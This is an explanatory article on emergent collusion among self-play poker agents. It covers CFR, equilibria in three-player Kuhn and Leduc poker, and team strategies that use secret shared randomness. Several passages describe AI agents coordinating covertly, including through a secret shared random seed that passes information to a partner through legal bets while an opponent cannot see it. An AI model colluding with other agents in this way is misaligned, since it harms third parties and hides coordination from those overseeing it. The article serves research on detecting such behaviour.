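# Emergent collusion among reinforcement learning agents in games with hidden information

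## What counts as collusion in a game with hidden cards

Collusion in a game is cooperation between two or more players that harms the others, using only the moves and information the rules allow. It requires at least three players and is hardest to spot when players hold private information, as in poker. Computer programs now learn such games by self-play, in which they play very many rounds against current or past copies of themselves and shift towards whatever wins. Nobody tells these programs how to bet, so two of them might learn to cooperate against a third without anyone asking them to. This is usually called emergent collusion.

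*Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012) describes a basic trick in which two poker partners raise and re-raise until the outsiders fold, after which the partner with weak cards folds to the partner with strong ones. In an invented three-player hand, Anna and Ben are partners and Carl is the dealer. Anna has put in a forced bet of 5 and Ben one of 10. Carl has a decent hand and raises to 20. Anna holds two aces and raises to 30. Ben holds a seven and a two, close to the worst cards in the game, and raises to 40. Carl would now have to double his stake to stay in against two opponents who both seem to have excellent cards, so he folds. Anna then raises to 50 and Ben folds.

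Carl has lost 20, Ben has lost 40 and Anna has won 60. Ben's 40 went to Anna, so if the two share their winnings afterwards, they are 20 ahead together. If Ben had been playing for himself, he would have folded at once and lost only his 10.

All of these moves are legal. Carl's fold was reasonable too, because a raise normally means good cards and he could not tell that Ben's didn't. This kind of bluff would not work in chess, where both sides see the whole board. Hidden cards also protect the pair afterwards, because Ben's seven and two go back into the pack without Carl seeing them.

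### Collusion and cheating

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, define collusion as two or more parties "deliberately cooperating to the detriment of the other parties". They distinguish it from cheating, which they define as using actions or information that the game's structure does not permit. Ben is cheating if he texts Anna his cards, but colluding if he raises after every raise of hers, whatever he holds. His raise doubles the effect of hers and drives the other players out of the hand.

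The house rules of the World Series of Poker (2023) forbid "collusion with another participant or any other form of cheating", which makes collusion a kind of cheating. Bleacher Report's *WSOP Probing Millionaire Maker Winner, Runner-Up Over Possible Collusion* quotes the series' tournament rules, which list chip dumping (losing chips to another player on purpose) and soft play (going easy on a friend) alongside secret signals and the sharing of card information. Britain's Gambling Commission names collusion and cheating separately but requires operators to deter, prevent and detect both. The distinction between collusion and cheating matters little to a casino, which wants to throw out everyone involved. It matters a good deal in the study of learning agents, because a simulated game enforces its own rules and an agent cannot show its cards to anyone unless a programmer has built a channel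 for that. Two agents in such a game can therefore act against a third only by making legal bets.

The word "deliberately" is harder to apply to trained agents. Human referees can ask about intent, and under the World Series rules, the same action may mean different things when different people take it, so a player's past record may count. There is no comparable way to establish the intent behind a trained network's raise. An investigator can establish how its designers rewarded it, whether anyone instructed it, and how its play affects the winnings of everyone at the table.

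### Instructed, rewarded, emergent, accidental

Those facts separate four cases that look much alike from Carl's chair.

Collusion is instructed when somebody tells the agents to collude, either by writing the rule into the program ("raise whenever your partner raises") or, with a language model, by asking for it in the prompt. It is rewarded when the agents learn for themselves how to play but their designer gives each of them credit for the other's gains. Mazrooei and colleagues made their colluders this way, by adding a fraction λ (the partner weight) of the partner's winnings to each agent's own. Such agents may find tricks that no human suggested, but their incentive to help each other still comes from the designer.

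Collusion is emergent when self-interested agents learn during training to cooperate against a third player, even though each is rewarded only for its own winnings and nobody mentions partners.

Accidental collusion is bad poker that happens to help another player. A weak player who calls too often, or raises at the wrong moments, can keep handing money to the neighbour on one side while hurting the neighbour on the other. Mazrooei and colleagues imitated this with "accidental" colluders that always play a strategy computed for a partnership with the player on their right (or, in another version, on their left), no matter who is sitting there, so any advantage that results is a coincidence. Accidental collusion is easy to confuse with emergent collusion in a record of play, and the best clue is who profits. An agent that helps a neighbour and gets nothing for it has made a mistake, which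 further training on its own winnings should tend to remove.

### How a hand of limit hold'em runs

Most of the poker experiments use some form of Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards from a 52-card deck. The player to the left of the dealer must put in a small blind and the next player a big blind, typically 5 and 10 chips, so there is something to win from the start. Four rounds of betting follow, with three shared cards dealt face up after the first round, one after the second and one after the third. On each turn, a player may fold (give up the hand and any chips already bet), call (match the current bet) or raise. The player with the best five-card hand from the private and shared cards wins the pot, unless all the others fold first. In limit hold'em, every raise has a fixed size and each round allows at most four, so Anna's raise to 50 in the hand above would have been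 the last.

The full game is very large, so Mazrooei and colleagues used a shortened version, [2-4] hold'em, with two betting rounds and up to four raises in each. The game ends after the second round, which follows the deal of the first three shared cards.

Researchers give results in mbb/g, thousandths of a big blind won per game, where a game is one hand. Carl's loss of 20 chips was two big blinds, or 2,000 mbb, in one hand. Averages over many hands are far smaller. In Mazrooei's thesis, three non-colluding strategies played a million hands of [2-4] hold'em without changing seats. The player who acted last won 276 mbb/g, and the other two lost 95 and 182. The winner's advantage came from acting last, with more information about what the others had done. Any test for collusion therefore has to rotate the seats so that this advantage isn't counted as collusion.

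Luck is an even bigger problem. In that match, the first-seat player's result on a single hand had a standard deviation of about 2,700 mbb, so even a million hands left an uncertainty of roughly ±5 mbb/g. A thousand hands would have left about ±168 mbb/g, enough to hide most of the effects that matter here.

The 2013 study gives a sense of how much colluding reduces accidental colluders' winnings. In matches between every three-way combination of fourteen kinds of agent, the strong non-colluding agent won 32 mbb/g on average. Strong agents that always colluded with the player on their left won 3.5, and those that colluded with the player on their right lost 10.7.

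### Information sets, zero-sum games and equilibrium

Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning that a player cannot see everything relevant to a decision. Game theorists call a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart an information set, and the player must act by the same rule in all of them. When Anna looks at her two aces, Ben could hold any of 1,225 hands from the remaining 50 cards, and for each of those, Carl could hold any of 1,128. These roughly 1.38 million possible deals form one information set for Anna. A strategy gives a probability for every available action at each of a player's information sets.

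This also draws an exact line between collusion and cheating. If Ben secretly tells Anna his cards, her 1.38 million possibilities shrink to 1,128, and she is playing a game whose information sets differ from those the rules define. If Ben only raises with a seven and a two, her information sets don't change.

A game is zero-sum when the players' results add up to zero at every possible ending. Poker among friends is zero-sum, since each chip won is a chip that someone lost. (A casino takes a fee from the pot, which the simulated games leave out.)

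A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player can gain by changing only its own. In symbols, if β* is the equilibrium, then for every player *i* and every alternative strategy β*ᵢ*,

*u*ᵢ(β*₋ᵢ, β*ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(β*₋ᵢ, βᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is the player's expected winnings and β*₋ᵢ stands for what everyone else is doing. With two players and a zero-sum game this is a powerful idea. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) recalls the minimax theorem, by which every finite game of that kind has an optimal strategy, possibly a randomised one, that guarantees its player a certain value no matter what the opponent does. A poker program that has found such a strategy does not need to know who it is up against.

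Equilibrium is a much less useful idea with more players. Facebook AI's account of Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, gives the example of players who each want to stand as far as possible from the others on a ring. Equal spacing is an equilibrium, but players can be equally spaced in infinitely many ways, and if each works out one of these independently, they will probably not end up equally spaced. A second weakness matters more for collusion. The definition considers only one player changing strategy at a time, so it does not cover Anna and Ben changing theirs together.

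### How agents learn by self-play

An agent trained by reinforcement learning has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. After each hand, it receives a reward, which in poker is usually the chips it won or lost. The training procedure then makes the actions that led to better results than expected more probable and the others less probable. In self-play, the opponents are copies of the agent, so they improve as it does. AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, is the best-known product of such methods, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) credits self-play with breakthroughs in StarCraft and poker as well.

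The hand at the beginning gives some reason to doubt that collusion will emerge easily under this procedure. Anna's reward is +60 and Ben's is −40. If Ben is a self-interested learner, the update after this hand ignores Anna's gain and makes him less likely to raise with a seven and a two. Training on his own winnings can favour the sacrifice only if he gets something back for it, in the same hand or a later one.

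Much of the poker research uses a different self-play algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2008. It tracks regret, which is how much more a player would have won with another action than with what it actually did. The strategies start out choosing at random and play each other repeatedly. After each round, the algorithm calculates what each action would have earned at each information set against the opponents' current strategies. Suppose folding loses 10 chips, calling wins 5 and raising loses 2, and the player has so far picked each a third of the time. Its average is a loss of 2.33. Calling would have done better by 7.33 and raising by 0.33, while folding would have done worse. In the standard version, the player next chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so it calls about 96 per cent of the time, raises about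 4 per cent and never folds. The algorithm adds up regrets over many rounds, weighting each by how likely chance and the other players were to bring the game to that point, hence the word "counterfactual".

Even the shortened version of hold'em has too many information sets for this, so researchers first group similar ones. The agent treats each group as one situation, and it plays worse when the groups are coarser.

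In two-player zero-sum games, the strategies that CFR produces approach a Nash equilibrium. Mazrooei and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed with three players, although the algorithm does well in practice. A CFR program came first in three-player limit hold'em at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. We therefore can't determine from theory alone how three trained CFR agents have learned to behave toward one another.

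### Why it takes a third player

If Anna and Ben play each other without Carl, whatever one wins the other loses, so their joint result is zero in every hand. They can agree to pass chips back and forth, but they can't increase their combined total because there is no third player to take chips from.

Two players can profit together from a game between them only if money comes in from outside it. This was possible at a 2025 tournament in Las Vegas. *WSOP nullifies result of ‘Millionaire Maker’ event after investigation* (Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025) reports a first prize of $1,255,180 and a second prize of $1,012,320, so the last two players would receive $2,267,500 between them whoever won. But one of them, Jesse Yaginuma, stood to collect another $1 million from a rival promoter if he came first. He won after trailing nine to one in chips, and viewers suspected that his opponent was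 losing on purpose. Yaginuma said there had been no deal. The organisers spoke of collusion, recognised no winner and split the remaining prize money between the two. In Card Player's *Op-ed* on the tournament's rules, the law professor Scott Burnham objects to the word "collusion" because he reads the rule they cited as applying to players who conspire against a third, and here there were only two.

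With Carl back at the table, Anna and Ben's combined winnings equal Carl's losses, which can be as large as his stack. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with seeing that three-player games differ from two-player games because they make coalitions possible. But a coalition isn't always profitable. *Sychronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) classifies all symmetric zero-sum games with three players and two moves each. In some of them, a player can always force a result of zero, whatever the other two do. In others, a coalition of two can push the third player's result below zero.

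### What would count as emergence

The question is whether agents that learn by self-play, each rewarded only for its own winnings, come to play like Anna and Ben, and whether this depends on knowing who their partner is. A case is convincing only if the pair gains, the outsider is harmed, and the agents were trained with no shared reward and no instruction to cooperate.

In a three-player zero-sum game, Carl's loss equals Anna and Ben's joint gain, so there is no need to measure both. His loss alone is weak evidence of collusion, because two strong players will take money from a weak one without cooperating. Researchers can test for cooperation by replacing Ben with an equally strong agent that has no history with Anna, rotating the seats, and checking whether Carl's losses shrink. The split of the gain also matters. If Anna wins more but Ben does worse over many hands than he would playing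 independently, he may just be playing badly in a way that benefits her.

The last condition concerns how the agents were trained, so records of the hands they played cannot show whether it is met. Checking it requires looking at the reward each agent received and anything its designers told it. Agents that began as copies of one network can still meet the condition if each copy's reward was its own chips.

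## What self-interested play allows when there are three or more players

Two players have no reason to cooperate in a zero-sum game, but adding a third player can give two of them a reason, even if the third makes no decisions. Any two-player game in which the players' interests partly agree becomes a three-player zero-sum game when a third player is added who has no moves and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two, as Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) point out in *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*. Three-player zero-sum games therefore include the familiar problems of cooperation between two selfish players, and the third player loses whatever the pair gains.

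### A prisoner's dilemma that Carl pays for

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by refusing. In the version below, each cell gives the payoffs of Anna, Ben and Carl, in that order.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 3, 3, −6 | 0, 5, −5 |
| **Anna defects** | 5, 0, −5 | 1, 1, −2 |

If Ben cooperates, Anna gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for her either way, and the same goes for Ben, so if both are self-interested, they both defect in a single game and Carl loses 2. If they could rely on each other to keep an agreement to cooperate, Carl would lose 6.

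Learning agents also end up defecting. Cooperating is strictly dominated here, meaning that another strategy does better whatever the other players do. Gibson (2013) proved in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* that common regret-minimising methods stop playing such strategies. With these payoffs, that happens almost at once. Suppose both agents start by cooperating half the time. Anna would earn 1.5 on average by cooperating and 3 by defecting, while her current mixture earns 2.25. Only defecting has positive regret, so she defects from the second round on, and so does Ben.

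Carl's loss of 2 is no evidence of collusion, because Anna and Ben would each have defected whatever the other did. An agreement would cost him another 4, and in a game played once neither of them has a reason to keep it. (Repetition can change this, since a player who expects to meet the same partner again has something to lose by defecting.)

### More than one equilibrium

Players can sometimes cooperate without sacrificing anything. Ganzfried and his co-authors use the example of a couple, Anna and Ben, who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. If both go to the opera, Anna gets 3 and Ben gets 2. If both go to the football, Anna gets 2 and Ben gets 3. If they go to different places, both get nothing. A third player, Carl, pays the bill, so he loses 5 when the other two meet and nothing when they don't.

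If Anna expects Ben to go to the opera, she does best by going too, and the same is true for Ben if he expects her to go. Neither has to keep a promise or care about the other's payoff, yet together they take 5 from Carl. Self-interest therefore protects a third player only when helping a partner lowers the helper's own payoff. When the joint action is each partner's best reply to the other, two self-interested learners could settle into it.

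This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, Carl's opponents both go to the opera or both go to the football, and he loses 5. In the third, each opponent independently picks their own favourite three times out of five, so they meet only 48 per cent of the time. On average, they win 1.2 each and Carl loses 2.4. Carl does nothing in all three equilibria, so his loss depends only on which one his opponents reach.

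This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium has the same value. Here the equilibria have different payoffs, and strategies from different equilibria may not work together, as with the players spacing themselves around a ring. If Anna plays her part of the opera equilibrium and Ben plays his part of the football one, both get nothing. Finding even one equilibrium is also hard in general, because the problem is PPAD-complete, and nobody knows an efficient method for problems in that class.

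### Three-player Kuhn poker

The same problem appears in three-player Kuhn poker, a very small poker game. The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. In the single round of betting, a player may bet one more chip, and the others may then call or fold. The highest card among the players who have not folded wins. In *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker*, Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant (2013) worked out a family of equilibria for this game by hand, after studying solutions that a version of CFR had produced.

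In all of these equilibria, the first player begins by checking (staying in without betting). The second player then has some freedom. At one extreme, it never bets at this point. At the other, it always bets with a 4 and also bluffs a quarter of the time when it holds a 1 or a 2. Write β for the larger of its two bluffing probabilities, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1/4. The average winnings per hand, in chips, are then

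*u*₁ = −(1/2 + β)/24, *u*₂ = −1/48, *u*₃ = (1 + β)/24.

The second player's own result does not contain β. In ninety-sixths of a chip, the two extremes compare as follows:

| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bluffing (β = 0) | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Most bluffing (β = 1/4) | −3 | −2 | +5 |

The second player can shift up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from the first player to the third by bluffing more, without lowering its own payoff or leaving equilibrium. The first player's losses can rise by half as a result, and the first player can't reduce them by changing its own strategy.

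Unlike the mistakes behind accidental collusion, bluffing from the second seat doesn't reduce the bluffer's own winnings. A self-interested learner in that seat has no reason to start or stop, so how much it helps the player in the third seat could depend on accidents of training. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl always sit in that order and take turns to go first. If none of them bluffs from the second seat, each breaks even over a round of three hands. If Anna alone starts bluffing the maximum when she sits second, Carl loses 1/96 of a chip per round, Ben gains it and Anna still breaks even. All three are playing equilibrium strategies in every hand.

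The sum is tiny, about one chip per 288 hands in this example, and would be very hard to detect amid the random variation in results. Anna's play is not collusion as long as she gets nothing in return. But it gives her a favour she can trade without losing anything, and a partner who returned it would lose nothing either.

An earlier textbook example was designed to have this property. Szafron and colleagues argue that in their example it arises unintentionally, in a real game. In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017), Billingham found the same freedom in a still smaller game when the starting pot is large enough, and noted that it could matter in repeated play. In *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards* (2018), he found that the equilibria have a very complex structure even with a few cards.

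A player in this game also cannot simply pick an equilibrium strategy and expect to receive its value. Szafron and colleagues give a case in which every player follows a strategy from the family, but the second and third players choose from different branches. The combination is then no longer an equilibrium, and the second player loses 3/96 of a chip per hand instead of 2/96. However, a second player who bluffs equally often with a 1 and a 2 will lose no more than 2/96, as long as the other players also use strategies from the family.

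In practice, an equilibrium strategy can still do well. Ganzfried and his co-authors entered one of the robust Kuhn strategies against ten programs from a class project, in matches of 3,000 hands with every seating order, and it won about a tenth more than the runner-up. In *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick, 2022), however, a program that began with an equilibrium strategy and then adapted to its opponents' observed play earned significantly more than exact equilibrium strategies. The class-project programs were separate entries, so we can't infer from the first result how the equilibrium strategy would fare against a pair working together.

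### Why self-play loses its guarantee

CFR's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games depends on averaging. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, their average strategies form an equilibrium to within 2ε. During training, Anna faces a long sequence of slightly different versions of Ben's strategy. Any fixed strategy she plays gets the same average result against that sequence as it would against Ben's average strategy.

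This no longer holds when she has two opponents. Suppose that Ben and Carl both raised in half of the training rounds and both folded in the other half. On average, each raises half the time. If they play these average strategies independently, one will raise while the other folds in half of all hands, a situation Anna never met in training.

Regret-minimising learners approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a joint plan at random in each round and tells each player their part. The plans form a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to one fixed strategy in advance. Training has no mediator, but the agents' shared history can have the same effect because each agent's next strategy depends on what the others did before.

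MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an example in which two players, Anna and Ben, each choose *a* or *b*. If both choose *a*, Anna gets 1 and Ben gets 0. If both choose *b*, Anna gets 0 and Ben gets 1. If they differ, each loses 1. Suppose they learn to play *a* together half the time and *b* together the other half, which earns each of them 0.5 on average. If someone then extracts their strategies separately, each plays *a* half the time independently of the other and loses 0.25 on average. If a third player, Carl, covers their combined gains and collects their combined losses, he loses 1 per round when they coordinate and gains 0.5 per round on average when they choose independently.

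Two agents trained together can thus hold an advantage over a third but lose it when they play their average strategies separately. The advantage can also disappear when an agent gets a new partner. MacQueen and Wright show this with a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players depend on hints. One player sees which of two hands chance has dealt and makes one of two signals, and the other two players must each choose the matching action. Either signal can stand for either hand. Across 30 separate training runs, some groups of CFR agents settled on one convention and some on the other. When agents from different runs played together, a player's payoff could fall by about 1, the whole prize.

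With three players, the guarantee that remains is Gibson's result that regret-minimising learners avoid strictly dominated play, which requires some extra conditions for CFR. Ganzfried and colleagues object that this is of little use in large games such as full Texas hold'em, where only a very small fraction of actions are dominated. The guarantee determines the outcome of the one-shot dilemma above, but not which equilibrium the couple will choose or how much the second player in Kuhn poker will bluff.

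### When self-play is still safe

MacQueen and Wright measure the danger by a strategy's vulnerability, meaning the difference between what it earns with its training partners' strategies and what it earns against the worst opponents in some given set:

Vulᵢ(*s*) = *u*ᵢ(*s*) − min *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*′₋ᵢ),

where the minimum runs over the strategies *s*′₋ᵢ that the opponents might use. They prove that it stays small in games with two properties.

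The game must be close to a constant-sum polymatrix game, in which each player in effect plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the results. Within each pair, one player's gain is the other's loss. The number δ is the largest error in any player's payoff when pairwise games replace the real one. If δ is zero, Anna and Ben together can take no more from Carl than the sum of what each takes separately.

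Their game Offense-Defense shows that that alone isn't enough. Carl can relax or defend, while Anna and Ben can each attack Carl or attack each other. In one equilibrium, Carl relaxes, Anna and Ben attack each other, and everyone scores zero. If only Anna switches to attacking Carl, she takes 1 from him but loses 1 to Ben, who is still attacking her. She gains nothing by switching, so the equilibrium holds. But if Anna and Ben both switch at the same time, each gains 1 and Carl loses 2. Carl could have defended without lowering his score, but he couldn't have learned to do so from his results while the other two were attacking each other.

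The further requirement, subgame stability, excludes such cases. Every approximate equilibrium of the whole game must also be nearly an equilibrium within each pair, so that nobody could gain more than a small amount γ in any pairwise game considered alone. In Offense-Defense, Anna could gain 1 in her game with Carl, and only her fear of Ben holds her back. When a game has both properties, a strategy that a regret-minimising learner finds through self-play satisfies

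Vulᵢ ≤ (*n* − 1)γ + 2δ,

where *n* is the number of players. For Offense-Defense, δ is 0 and γ is 1, so the formula allows a loss of 2, exactly what Carl suffers.

To test whether poker qualifies, MacQueen and Wright trained agents on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. They ran CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, 900 times from different random starting points, in 30 batches of 30. Among the strategies it found, the game was very close to a stable set of pairwise games, with δ averaging 0.009 and γ 0.004 in the game's units of payoff. When strategies from different runs played together, a player's payoff fell by less than the formula's upper bound, even in the worst case. The bounds were between 1.9 and 3.1 times the actual figure.

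This is close to the test of replacing Ben with an equally strong stranger. If Anna and Ben had learned a private way of cooperating in one run, Anna should have lost money when a Ben from another run took his seat, but players lost very little. However, the test would miss a habit that players learned in every run, and strategies were fairly similar across runs. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the two most different strategy sets in a batch were typically about 0.22 apart.

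MacQueen and Wright conjecture that self-play works in multiplayer Texas hold'em for the same reason, because good players stay within a part of the game that can be described well as a set of contests between pairs of players. The full game is too large for them to check this. Even the results for Leduc are in some dispute. Earlier researchers had reported that CFR stayed well away from equilibrium in Leduc, where a player could still gain 0.130 by switching strategies after 100 million rounds. MacQueen and Wright found a gain of at most 0.017 after 10,000 rounds. *Score-Based Equilibrium Learning in Multi-Player Finite Games with Imperfect Information* (Lu, Zhu and Zhao, 2023) reports that a newer learning method significantly outperforms CFR in the same game.

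The Leduc result has a larger limitation for studying collusion because it covers only opponents who learned by the same kind of self-play, each for its own winnings. In Bad Card, another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, two players hold good cards and one holds a bad card. The game splits exactly into pairwise contests if nobody ever folds a good card, but not otherwise. A self-interested learner has no reason to fold a good card, but a colluder might do so as a favour, and the guarantee that holds among self-interested players would not cover that.

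### Checking down a hand in a tournament

In tournaments, self-interest alone can make two players look like partners. The poker site Replay Poker calls this implicit collusion. One player is all in, meaning that he has bet his last chips, and the remaining players stop betting against each other except with their strongest hands. They do so without any arrangement, because more hands left in at the end give a better chance that somebody knocks him out. (*Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) uses the term more widely, for players who signal to each other within the rules and share no profit outside the game.)

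Suppose three players remain in a tournament that pays $600 for first place, $400 for second and nothing for third. Anna and Ben have 4,500 chips each and Carl has 1,000. Carl goes all in and both call, which makes a pot of 3,000. Before the last round of betting, Anna has a poor hand. If everyone shows their cards, Ben will win the pot 45 per cent of the time, Carl 35 and Anna 20. If Anna bluffs and Ben folds, she has only Carl to beat, which we assume she does 40 per cent of the time.

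To convert chips into expected prize money, players use the Independent Chip Model, which *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (2009) describes as the best-known model for players of roughly equal ability. The model sets each player's chance of finishing first equal to their share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for second place. If Anna wins the pot, Carl is out and she holds 65 per cent of the chips, so her expected prize is 0.65 × $600 + 0.35 × $400 = $530. If Ben wins it, Carl is out and Anna's expected prize is $470. If Carl wins it, all three are still in and Anna has 35 per cent of the chips, so she will finish first 35 per cent of the time and second about 34 per cent of the time, which is worth $345. Compared with winning the pot, losing it to Ben costs Anna $60 and losing it to Carl costs her $185.

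| | Anna checks | Anna bluffs and Ben folds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Carl goes out | 65% | 40% |
| Anna's expected chips | 4,100 | 4,700 |
| Anna's expected prize | $438 | $419 |
| Ben's expected prize | $453 | $395 |
| Carl's expected prize | $108 | $186 |

A bluff that always works would bring Anna 600 chips on average but lower her expected prize by $19, so she should check, even if she dislikes Ben and never expects to see him again. Checking leaves Carl's expected prize $78 lower than bluffing would, and it may well look to him as if Anna and Ben had a deal.

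Replacing Ben with a stranger would not help Carl, because Anna's calculation would be the same. The cooperation comes from the prize structure. In a cash game, where each chip is worth the same amount of money, Anna would do better to bluff. Agents in simulated poker with chip rewards, such as the [2-4] hold'em that Mazrooei and colleagues used, don't have this reason to cooperate.

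## What two players gain by agreeing a joint plan before the game

Suppose Anna and Ben can agree on anything before the cards are dealt but can't communicate afterwards. How much they gain from this depends partly on whether they share a source of randomness that Carl can't see. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a very small game to show the effect.

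Anna chooses top or bottom, and Ben chooses left or right without seeing her choice. Carl, who sees neither choice, picks the west table or the east table. At the west table he loses 1 if Anna and Ben chose top and left. At the east table he loses 1 if they chose bottom and right. Otherwise he loses nothing. Anna and Ben split whatever he loses.

| Anna and Ben's choices | Carl at west table | Carl at east table | Chance with separate coins | Chance with a shared coin |
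|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, left | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Top, right | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bottom, left | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bottom, right | 0 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If Anna and Ben always play top and left, Carl goes to the east table and loses nothing, so the pair has to be unpredictable. If each tosses a separate coin to choose a move, all four combinations are equally likely and Carl loses 1/4 on average at either table.

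No other way of mixing independently does better. If Anna picks top with probability *p* and Ben picks left with probability *q*, Carl loses *pq* at the west table and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) at the east table. The product of these two losses is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*). Both *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) are at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16. At least one of the two losses is therefore at most 1/4, and Carl picks the table with the smaller loss.

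When Anna and Ben toss separate coins, half the rounds produce combinations that don't hurt Carl at either table. If they instead toss one coin that both of them see and Carl doesn't, they can play top and left on heads, and bottom and right on tails. Carl then loses 1/2 on average wherever he sits. They can't do better, because the chances of the two harmful combinations add up to at most 1. The advantage grows with the number of options. With ten tables and ten choices each for Anna and Ben, Carl would lose 1/100 on average if they randomised separately and 1/10 if they shared a draw.

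The coin has to stay secret, since Carl could always pick the safe table if he saw it. For the same reason, playing many rounds gives Anna and Ben no substitute for the coin as long as Carl remembers everything, because he has seen every earlier move that they could use to coordinate. (Against an opponent with a limited memory they can sometimes do better, within a bound that Bavly and Peretz prove.)

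### Team-maxmin equilibrium, with and without a shared draw

The figure of 1/4 is the value of a team-maxmin equilibrium, a concept that von Stengel and Koller introduced in 1997. Anna and Ben care only about their combined winnings, each randomises independently, and they choose the pair of strategies that earns the most against Carl's best reply. In the version with ex ante coordination, they draw a joint plan at random just before play. Written out, the two values are

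*v*(separate) = max over *a*, *b* of [min over *c* of *u*(*a*, *b*, *c*)],

*v*(joint) = max over *μ* of [min over *c* of *u*(*μ*, *c*)],

where *a*, *b* and *c* are strategies for Anna, Ben and Carl, *u* is Anna and Ben's expected total, and *μ* is a probability distribution over pairs of complete plans, one for each partner.

The joint value can't be lower than the value when the players randomise separately, because *μ* can be a distribution in which they do so. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018) note in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* that it can be higher by a factor proportional to the number of possible endings of the game.

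A shared coin also restores the minimax theorem. If Carl had to announce first that he would pick each table half the time, Anna and Ben could play top and left and take 1/2 from him. If they had to announce their strategies first, they could guarantee only 1/4 without a shared coin. The coin raises that guarantee to 1/2, so the order no longer matters, just as in a two-player zero-sum game.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) describes the team-maxmin equilibrium as the best Nash equilibrium for the team; others can be much worse for it. In the two-table game, suppose Anna plays top, Ben plays left and Carl sits at the east table. Carl loses nothing. Anna can't gain by switching to bottom, since Ben still plays left, and Ben can't gain by switching to right. Two learners who each adjust only their own play could keep playing this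 way indefinitely.

### How a secret plan carries information

In a card game, a complete plan specifies what each partner will do with every possible hand after every possible sequence of bets. Suppose Anna and Ben have two plans. Anna opens with a bet when her card is high under one plan, and when it is low under the other. They choose between the plans at random before the deal. When Anna bets, Ben knows which plan they drew, so he learns whether her card is high or low. Their opponent, Carl, sees the same bet but doesn't know which plan she is following.

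The partners don't need to communicate during play because each already knows how the other would act in any situation. They share information only through legal bets, so this is collusion and not cheating in the sense used here, although the World Series of Poker rules against secret signals would presumably cover it. Two poker programs could make the same random draw by starting their random number generators from the same secret number.

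In the correlated equilibria of the previous section, each player had to find it worthwhile to follow the mediator. Farina and colleagues drop this requirement because the team members share their winnings. A plan may therefore have Ben lose 40 chips with a seven and a two, as long as Anna gains more than 40.

### A player who forgets its own cards

Treating Anna and Ben as one player who wants their combined winnings turns the game into a two-player game against Carl. It differs from an ordinary two-player game because the merged player sees Anna's cards when acting for her, then has to decide for Ben as if it had never seen them. Game theorists call this imperfect recall.

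Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player who never forgets loses nothing by randomising afresh at every decision. CFR relies on this result when it treats each information set separately. A player who forgets, however, can lose by randomising this way. In the two-table game, the merged player chooses top or bottom, forgets which, and then chooses left or right. Randomising afresh at each step makes the two choices independent and earns 1/4. The player can earn 1/2 only by picking a whole plan at random at the start.

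In three-player Kuhn poker with four cards, each player has 16 information sets with two actions each. That gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 whole plans per player and about 4.3 billion pairs of plans for Anna and Ben, though many of these differ only in situations that never arise. Finding the best mixture of pairs is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for all such games, and a good approximation is also hard to find. Even computing the team's best reply to a fixed strategy that Carl has announced is NP-hard.

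Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, settle how hard it is to compute a team's best strategy when there are teams on both sides. The problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete if teammates share random draws and Σ₂ᴾ-complete if they randomise separately. Σ₂ᴾ contains Δ₂ᴾ and is probably larger, so sharing draws, which makes a team stronger, also makes its best strategy easier to compute in this sense.

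### Computing the plans

Farina and colleagues remove the forgetting by moving all of Anna's decisions to the start. In their auxiliary game, the team first picks a complete plan for Anna, which Carl doesn't see. Her moves then follow automatically, like the deal of the cards, and the team makes only Ben's decisions. It knows Anna's plan but never sees her cards, so it has nothing to forget. The auxiliary game is therefore a two-player game with perfect recall, and its Nash equilibria correspond exactly to the best coordinated strategies in the original game.

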